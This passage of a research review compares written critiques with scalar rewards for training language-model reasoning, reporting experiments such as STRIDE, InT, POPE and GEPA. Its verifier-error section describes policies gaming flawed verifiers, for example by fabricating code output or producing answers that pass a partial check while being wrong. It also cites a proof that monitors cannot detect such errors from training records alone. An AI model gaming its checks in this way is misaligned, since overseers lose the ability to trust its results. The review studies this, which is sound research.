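Weak baselines can also exaggerate a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores reported in reinforcement learning papers and those from official and standardized evaluations. For STRIDE, a useful comparison is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the developers' own finished version of the maths model. It scores 83.6% on MATH-500, 9 points above the GRPO baseline and only 1 point below STRIDE, but STRIDE leads it by 8 points on average across all five maths tests.

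### Words or more chances?

Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen policy with and without the critiques' text in the restart prompts to find out what the critiques contributed. The last column shows how often a restart led to a right answer on problems the policy had failed.

| Restart from | Words in prompt | MATH-500 | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts (GRPO) | – | 74.6 | – |
| Faulty step only | No | 74.8 | 1.2% |
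| Faulty step only | Yes | 78.5 | 3.4% |
| Every step up to the faulty one | No | 79.1 | 3.8% |
| Every step up to the faulty one | Yes | 84.6 | 6.8% |

Written feedback raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points with one restart point and by 5.5 with several. Adding restart points raised it by 4.3 without written feedback and by 6.1 with it, so the two changes were about equally useful. A critique of the faulty step alone gave 78.5%, less than the 81.4% that TANGO achieved by turning its verifier's comments into step scores.

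The restarts without written feedback also undercut the claim that scalar rewards provide no signal on these problems. Every continuation received only a 1 or a 0, yet the model still solved some of the failed problems. The verifier showed roughly where the error was, but not what it was. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise has the policy locate its own error, restart there and learn from the outcomes of several continuations. This method outperformed both GRPO and restarts from random steps.

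Restarting from more steps may help partly because it gives the policy more attempts. If the first error is in step 6 and each prompt gets five continuations, restarting from every step gives the policy 30 more attempts, while restarting from the faulty step gives it five. The experiment did not equalize these numbers, and it had no control in which the policy made the same number of attempts from scratch.

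That control matters because a model can fail a problem five times and still have a pass rate above zero. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, it will fail all five attempts 59% of the time. A few more ordinary attempts would probably have solved some of the 6.8% that STRIDE corrected.

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on much harder problems. They chose 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times each. The model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, found the first error and wrote one replacement step. It then made 32 attempts to continue from that step.

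| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Share of attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Its own steps before the first error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Those steps and a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| Those steps and a correction written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

Restarting just before the error was no better than starting over, which is consistent with the tiny gain from STRIDE's single restart without written feedback. Replacing the wrong step helped greatly when the model could consult a reference solution, but without that solution, the model solved only seven more problems than it did with fresh attempts. STRIDE's verifier has no reference solution either, but unlike the model in this experiment, it was trained to judge solutions, so its critiques might help more.

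### Can a false critique do harm?

Zhang and colleagues say that STRIDE guarantees harmless improvement even when the verifier is wrong. They argue that a false critique leads to wrong answers, so every continuation gets a reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update.

This holds only if all the continuations fail. Suppose the policy has correctly written 2x = 8, and a false critique calls for 2x = 18 instead. Four continuations follow the critique and get x = 9, while one ignores it and gets x = 4. The successful continuation has an advantage of +2 and the others have −0.5, so the update sensibly trains the policy to ignore the critique. But a continuation would get the same +2 if it reached the right answer through a faulty argument or copied it from the critique.

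Accurate critiques do not guarantee improvement either. The restart updates raise the chance of success on prompts that contain comments and partial solutions. The same network also answers ordinary prompts, and the restart objective does not stop an update from making those answers worse.

The experiments support a weaker claim, that STRIDE tolerates a bad verifier. With a verifier frozen before any training, the policy scored 75.2% on MATH-500, slightly above GRPO's original 74.6% but the same as GRPO with larger batches. Freezing the verifier later in its training gave better results, and training it throughout gave the best. GPT-5 judged that the verifier located errors accurately 8% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. The share of critiques it rated helpful rose from 12% to 75%.

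The untrained verifier's 75.2% is well below the 79.1% from restarts without written comments that used a trained verifier. Bad comments and poorly chosen restart points therefore removed most of the method's potential gain, though the policy still did no worse than GRPO. Keeping the reward tied to the final answer seems to help, since accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.6% when Zhang and colleagues added step scores to STRIDE.

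### Partial solutions as hints

A trainer can also make a hard problem easier by giving the model the opening of a correct solution instead of a critique. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, selected 1,000 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed 512 times. They kept sampling until the model had solved each problem once, which showed that its pass rate was above zero despite the 512 failures. They then cut each solution off at three points between 40% and 80% of its length.

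The policy trained on finishing these partial solutions and on the original problems, with an ordinary outcome reward. The update excluded the tokens of the supplied openings, so the policy never learned to imitate them directly. On the original training problems, its final accuracy was more than 45 points higher than that of the strongest alternative, which imitated the full solutions before reinforcement learning. The policy also reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

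In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took the openings from solutions written by people. They used problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times each. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening that let the model succeed once, and they trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints. The table shows how the model did on the problems after training, without hints.

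| Training | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made a large difference on problems that the model had seemed unable to solve, and hints helped further. The advantage of hints was much greater when the training set also included 1,000 easier problems. In that setting, the model solved 14.0% of the hard problems on the first attempt after training with hints, but only 2.2% after ordinary training, which mostly improved the policy on problems it could already solve.

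Yang and colleagues tested hints and their corrected steps on 176 problems. The model solved 18 with a correction, 11 with a hint, and 25 with both together. The comparison was unfair to hints because they had chosen these problems after 16 attempts with hints had failed.

### Why first attempts might improve

STRIDE's test scores are for first attempts, although its restarts train the policy with comments in the prompt. Song and colleagues found that training on second attempts with critiques usually did little to improve first attempts, so it is unclear why STRIDE succeeds, and Zhang and colleagues do not test an explanation.

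The experiments with partial solutions offer a likely mechanism. In one test, Setlur and colleagues trained a policy only on problems that came with the opening of a solution, and its accuracy without the opening improved too, an effect they call *back-generalization*. The improvement took longer to appear when the openings were very long.

The policy did more than memorize the openings. On one problem, many openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the policy initially used it in almost 90% of its continuations. During training, it switched to a theorem of Dirichlet that had appeared in fewer than 2%. The same change appeared in its solutions without an opening, presumably because the same network produces both.

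Qu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on overlap between attempts with a hint and attempts without one. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a policy that starts from a hint also practises reasoning close to the start of the problem. To test this, they told the policy to continue without restating or revisiting the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them.

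STRIDE's restarts should overlap with first attempts even more. The partial solutions are the policy's own, so it may well write the same steps again at test time, and the earliest restart has no partial solution or comments in its prompt. In Song and colleagues' two-attempt training, every second attempt follows a complete solution and a critique. This overlap could explain much of the benefit of restarting from several steps. But restarting only from the faulty step also improved first attempts by 3.7 points more with written feedback than without it, so the policy apparently kept some of what it learned from the critiques.

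## Where does the extra information in a critique come from, and when is there none?

In the *InT* experiment, a model's corrections to its own failed solutions helped far more when it could consult a reference solution. The same model wrote the corrections in both cases, so most of the advantage came from the reference solution.

### Three sources of information

An environment can provide facts that the policy could not work out by thinking. An error message can identify the input that crashed a program, and the policy may be able to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game only by playing it. A person or a stronger model can pass on knowledge that the policy lacks, from a small hint to the complete answer. A model that criticizes its own work has only the problem, its attempt and what it learned in training.

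The methods in earlier sections draw on these sources in different proportions. Song and colleagues used a critic much larger than the policy, so their two methods mostly pass on a stronger model's knowledge. SDPO relies on the environment, which supplies error messages and identifies which of the policy's own programs are correct. STRIDE's verifier is about as large as the policy and is not given a reference solution. Its critiques can therefore draw only on knowledge that models of that size already have and on what the verifier learned from right-or-wrong checks.

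Users can also supply facts about what they want. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions of flawed responses with and without the user's feedback. On realistic data, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. On flaws the researchers had introduced deliberately, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small one's from 43% to 78%. The small model gained more in both settings, presumably because the large one could find more of the flaws by itself.

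### Why self-criticism adds no new facts

In the earlier coin example, Ben misreports Ann's toss one time in ten, so his report carries 0.53 bits about it. Suppose Carol hears only Ben's report and writes a long, careful essay about the toss. Her essay cannot carry more than 0.53 bits about it, however well she writes. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

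I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

For self-criticism, X is the right answer, Y is everything the model has to work with, and Z is the critique. Sampling the critique at random adds no information about X, because the random choices are independent of it. If the critic also receives the result of an outside check on whether the attempt succeeded, its critique can carry up to one more bit, but an outcome reward would carry the same bit.

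The inequality does not account for limits on computation, so applied strictly, it implies that even a teacher's full solution carries no information. The answer to 2x + 5 = 13, for example, follows from the equation, so it has zero entropy for a reader with the equation and unlimited computing power. Students learn from worked solutions because their time and ability are limited.

### Information that a model can use

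*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces the ideal reader with a limited one. It gives the example of encrypted messages, which may have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader could realistically use. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average surprise that any of these predictors achieves:

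H_V(Y | X) = min E[ −log₂ f(Y | X) ], over all f in V

The usable information in X is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, processing can increase the usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a message does this without adding facts.

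Self-criticism can help in the same way. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 25% at first and 50% after writing and reading a critique of its attempt. The surprisal of the right answer falls from 2 bits to 1, so the critique provides 1 bit of usable information on this problem. For a single problem, the amount can also be negative. If a misleading critique lowers the probability to 12.5%, the surprisal rises to 3 bits, so the critique provides −1 bit.

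*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* shows this effect in language models. A model rescored its own failed solutions, as in self-distillation, with either a reference solution or a critique in its prompt. The critique came from a critic that had read the same reference solution. The researchers measured how much the added text shifted the model's predictions just after the first error, compared with just after correct sentences. As a control, they subtracted the shift produced by a reference or critique written for a different problem. The table gives the results in standard deviations, averaged over three sets of problems. A value near zero means the model did not react to the error.

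| Text in the prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The model's own critique | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The reference solution had little effect on rescoring because rescoring does not make the model look for where the two solutions diverge. Writing a critique does, and it helped models use the reference solution, especially the largest one. GPT-5.2's critiques worked much better, so skill at finding errors matters as well as access to the answer. Its lead may be somewhat inflated because GPT-5.2 was one of the two models that approved the error labels.

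In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), a coach model reads an actor model's attempt at a task and writes advice for the actor's next attempt. Both start as the same Qwen3 model, and only the coach is trained. This training improved results in maths, but the largest gains were in text games whose rules the actor had to discover. A record of play contains facts from the environment that the coach can learn to extract. In maths, the coach sees only the problem and the actor's reasoning, so all it can do is make that reasoning easier to use.

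*Feedback Friction* (2025) finds that models can also fail to use good external feedback. The study ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the mechanism. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly.

### When the critique contains the answer

A critic that knows the answer can reveal it in a critique. Training on such critiques may work only because they contain the answer, and training on the answers directly might be simpler.

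In one experiment in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), a model is given the correct letter for a multiple-choice science question and asked to criticize its own failed attempt. If there are four options, a model that knows its choice was wrong needs at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits to identify the right one, and the letter supplies that information. The rest of the critique is the model's attempt to explain why that letter is correct. This may still be useful, since explaining a known answer is often easier than finding it. But an improvement over outcome rewards would not show that self-criticism works when the answer is unknown.

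Leakage is harder to notice when the critic corrects individual steps. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a 32-billion-parameter critic read the reference solution and rewrote the wrong steps in a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts. When an attempt was unpromising from the start, the critic wrote a complete alternative solution, and the resulting update resembled training on the reference solution. To limit this, the researchers left out problems they considered beyond the small model's reach.

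The method's 16-point lead over GRPO may also have come from running the self-teacher with thinking mode on and the policy with it off. Adhinarta and colleagues got large gains from that combination even with no solution in the prompt. The 5-point lead over self-distillation from reference solutions does not have this problem, since both methods used the same setting. But it was measured on only 30 test problems, and the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on those same problems.

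Giving one group of policies the answer without a critique can help detect whether critiques leak the answer. In *Critique-GRPO*, step-by-step critiques helped a model revise its failed solutions, while the correct final answer alone did not. The critiques must therefore have contributed something beyond the final answer, though this may have been the steps of a solution.

### What the theory of language feedback assumes

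Xu and colleagues proved that feedback on the first wrong dial of a combination lock can exponentially shorten the search for the combination. Their theory applies to critics that know something the learner does not. In their setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words, but never sees the reward the action earns. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action.

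A *hypothesis* is a text that fully describes the task, including which actions earn rewards. The algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that conflict with the feedback. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it acts on the hypothesis that promises the highest reward. Over T attempts, its regret is at most about

T^(3/4) × √(transfer eluder dimension)

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of distinct hypotheses. If the dimension is finite, the average loss per attempt approaches zero. For a lock with ten dials and eight settings each, the square root is about 33,000 when the feedback indicates only whether the combination is correct, and about 9 when it gives the position of the first wrong dial. These are upper limits, so they do not show how much regret must occur.

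The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among those the agent considers. The agent must also be able to work out how much reward an action would earn under each hypothesis, and to tell whether a hypothesis fits the feedback. For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent guesses heads and the feedback is "match", it must rule out a chance of 0. Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, so that the true hypothesis fits it best on average.

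Self-criticism does not bring the same benefit because it provides no new evidence against any hypothesis. At most, it can help the agent notice a conflict it has overlooked. A critic that consistently makes the same error violates the assumption that feedback is unbiased and could lead the agent to reject the true hypothesis.

HELiX earned more reward at Battleship and Minesweeper than an agent that considered one hypothesis at a time. Both agents received the same feedback, so the experiments compare ways of using written feedback and don't test whether it is better than scalar rewards.

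### The same judgement as words and as a score

To compare words with scores fairly, an experiment should derive both from the same judgement. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated tasks such as parking a car and hammering a nail, though their policies were small control networks, not language models.

The researchers used rules to label each recorded action with text describing the current stage of the task, whether the action was good, and how to move. A small language model learned to predict the labels from the actions. The policy then learned to imitate expert actions and to choose actions that would get the same labels as the expert's. In other versions, they reduced each label to a scalar reward or a set of categories. The table shows average success rates over eight tasks for a feedforward policy,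 which outputs an action directly, and a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action.

| Training signal | Feedforward policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| Expert actions and scalar rewards | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Expert actions and categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Expert actions and text | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Text beat scalar rewards by about 5 points with both policies. The categories did only slightly better than the scalars, although Yang and colleagues state that the categories encode the same information as the text. For the feedforward policy, more than half of the gap between text and categories comes from the hammering task, where adding categories lowered success from 96.0% to 75.6%. The form of the signal evidently affected training even when the information was the same.

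On a task of placing a lid on a box, the researchers also shuffled the labels so that they described the wrong actions. The feedforward policy's success rate fell from 80.4% to 55.6%, close to the 54.8% it achieved without labels. With accurate but wordier labels, it succeeded 68.0% of the time. This policy therefore benefited from the content of the labels, and extra words made them less useful. The differences were smaller for the diffusion policy and could be due to chance.

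Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, made a similar comparison with language models and open-ended requests, such as writing a chapter of a travel guide. A feedback model assessed each response against a list of criteria. In one version, it gave a score from 1 to 10, which GRPO used as the reward. In the other, it wrote general advice for similar requests, and the policy learned by distillation from a copy of the initial policy that had this advice in its prompt.

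When Qwen3-8B was both the policy and the feedback model, its score on new requests rose from 78.1 to 79.2 with numerical rewards and to 80.0 with advice. With GPT-4o as the feedback model, the two methods were almost equal, at 80.4 with numerical rewards and 80.7 with advice. Advice had a clearer lead of about 3 points on WildBench, a separate set of requests. Even when Qwen3-8B criticized its own answers, GPT-4o had written the criteria, so the policy also received outside knowledge.

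Another experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter feedback model, and varied what the policy learned from.

| Training signal | Score on new requests |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| One of ten fixed instructions, such as "Improve factual accuracy" | 66.3 |
| Score from 1 to 10, using GRPO | 67.7 |
| Full critique of the response | 67.9 |
| The criteria alone | 68.1 |
| General advice based on the response | 68.6 |

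The criteria alone, without any comment on the response, gave 3.3 of the 3.8 points gained with advice. Most of the benefit could therefore come from learning how responses are graded, and little from diagnosing the policy's mistakes. GPT-4o also graded the final test using criteria of the same kind.

The number of bits does not explain the results either. A score from 1 to 10 and a choice among ten instructions can each carry at most 3.3 bits, but the score worked better. Ye and colleagues calculate that 1,024 tokens of advice could carry up to 17,600 bits, but they note that this does not measure useful supervision. Comparing scores with advice also partly compares training methods, because GRPO trains the model to maximize a score, while distillation trains it to match a teacher.

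### Execution feedback that did not help

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether facts from the environment improve self-distillation. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote GPU kernels (programs for graphics processors) for five tasks from the KernelBench collection. A kernel counted as a success if it was correct and ran faster than the standard version. One version of the self-teacher received execution feedback, including compiler results, error traces and running times, and the other did not. The table shows success rates for three random seeds.

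| Self-distillation | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With execution feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| Without execution feedback | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

Results for the same method differed by up to 17 points between seeds, far more than the average gap of 4 points between methods. Feedback did worse with every seed, by 3 to 5 points, so there is no sign that it helped. Three runs on five tasks are too few to show that it does harm.

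Barnes suggests that the feedback was redundant because the rewards were already dense. KernelBench measures how much faster a kernel runs, which gives a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. A model of this size may also already have the information that an error message would provide.

The experiment does not test the first explanation, since it did not vary how dense the rewards were. Self-distillation also replaced the reward-based advantages, so it is unclear how the speed scores would have guided the version without feedback. Another possible explanation is that there were few errors to report, since earlier reinforcement learning had already raised the share of correct kernels to 98.4%. The main remaining problem was speed, and a running time shows that a kernel is slow but not how to make it faster. In SDPO's own tests on programming contests, where the policy often failed,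 environment feedback did help.

The training also seems to have worked poorly. The unadapted model succeeded in 39.8% of its samples on the same five tasks, a higher rate than either version of self-distillation achieved. The results are therefore weak evidence about what feedback could add.

### Using critiques to improve prompts

Written feedback can also improve a model's prompt without changing its parameters. *GEPA* (2025) tries a prompt on some problems and has a language model revise the prompt using written feedback on the results. It keeps the prompts that do best on individual problems, even if their average is lower, so the search does not settle too early on one approach. With Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO by an average of 6% across six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

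The result shows that written feedback can make a small number of rollouts very useful. It does not isolate the effect of the written feedback, because GRPO changed the model's parameters while GEPA changed its prompt.

Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, also optimized prompts, but used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write them. In most experiments, the model's input included earlier prompts with their scores and critiques. The table shows accuracy on three reasoning tasks.

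| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained prompt writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguation QA | 57.1% | 63.9% | 65.4% |
| Dyck Languages | 63.3% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Web of Lies | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.1% |

The largest lead over GEPA was on Web of Lies, the only task where the prompt writer did not use the stored critiques. Critiques made training up to 2.4 times faster, but Sayana and colleagues describe the effect on final performance as modest. In these experiments, scalar rewards were enough to find good prompts, and critiques mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. Each task had fewer than 50 test examples, so the exact differences are uncertain.

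### What a wrong verifier does

The methods so far assume that the verifier or critic is mostly right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied what happens when a verifier makes consistent mistakes. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to the scalar reward.

| Verifier's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
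| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Improves more slowly, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Improves more slowly, with a similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to near zero |

Wrongly rejecting good answers did surprisingly little lasting harm. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to do the sums in Chinese. Wrongly accepting bad answers was more dangerous because the policy learned to produce them. When the verifier accepted bad answers containing "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly sound reasoning, but when the word was "python", it wrote code and made up the output.

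The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but the outcome was worse. The one-sided errors apparently taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Such errors can go undetected during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor can tell from the prompts, responses and verdicts alone whether any accepted answers are wrong. With the same verifier, training would proceed in the same way and leave the same record whether every accepted answer was right or some were wrong.

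They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits of whether accepted answers were correct, accuracy reached 97.2%. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%.

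### Are written errors easier to catch?

Neither study tested written critiques, but the proof by Moya and colleagues extends to them when the critic has the same blind spot as the verifier and would write the same comments whether or not the accepted answers were right. In that case, the comments contain no information about the errors either.

A written critique could still make an outside audit easier. If a critic wrote "correct, because the last two digits match", a person who knew the task would see what the critic had missed, which a reward of 1 would not show. However, a critique may not reveal the real reason for a verdict, because Wang and colleagues found that models can reach the right verdict with a flawed critique.

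A false critique can also mislead a model more than a false score. If a verifier gives a correct solution a reward of 0, the policy becomes less likely to write that solution, but the reward does not point to any particular mistake. A false critique such as "this should be 2x = 18" points a self-teacher towards one wrong step. If the critic makes the same mistake on many problems, the policy could learn it as a general rule. A correct check of the final answer, as in STRIDE, limits this risk.

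In the robot experiments of Yang and colleagues, the language model o4-mini wrote labels whose advice on movement agreed with the rules only 18.8% of the time. With these labels, the feedforward policy succeeded 55.2% of the time, about the same as with shuffled labels or none. The inaccurate labels therefore neither helped nor harmed the policy here, perhaps because it was also imitating expert actions. A policy that learned only from the critic would not have that protection.

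### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair test of written feedback would use the same critic, with the same access to the answer, for every group of policies. It could also keep the training method the same by putting a score into the prompt as text, much as Song and colleagues did when they replaced critiques with a statement of whether the answer was correct. The table compares a full critique with several alternatives.

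| Replace the critique with | What a gain from the full critique would then show |
|---|---|
| The same critic's score | The words add something to the score |
| The right answer alone | The benefit is more than a leaked final answer |
| A critique of a different failed attempt at the same problem | The critique helps by addressing this particular attempt |
| A critique from a different problem | The benefit does not come merely from having a critique in the prompt |
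| An empty critique | The benefit does not come merely from another attempt or another training step |

A critique of a different attempt at the same problem is an especially useful control because it can reveal as much about the answer as the matching critique while diagnosing the other attempt's mistake. If it works as well, the policy is probably learning the solution and not why its own attempt failed.

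The groups should also use the same amount of computation, counting the critic and any self-teacher. In the KernelBench experiments, self-distillation with feedback processed about 652,000 tokens, compared with 313,000 for a reward-based update with the same number of rollouts. A fair scalar baseline could use the difference for more rollouts, which would sometimes find the right answer without a critique.
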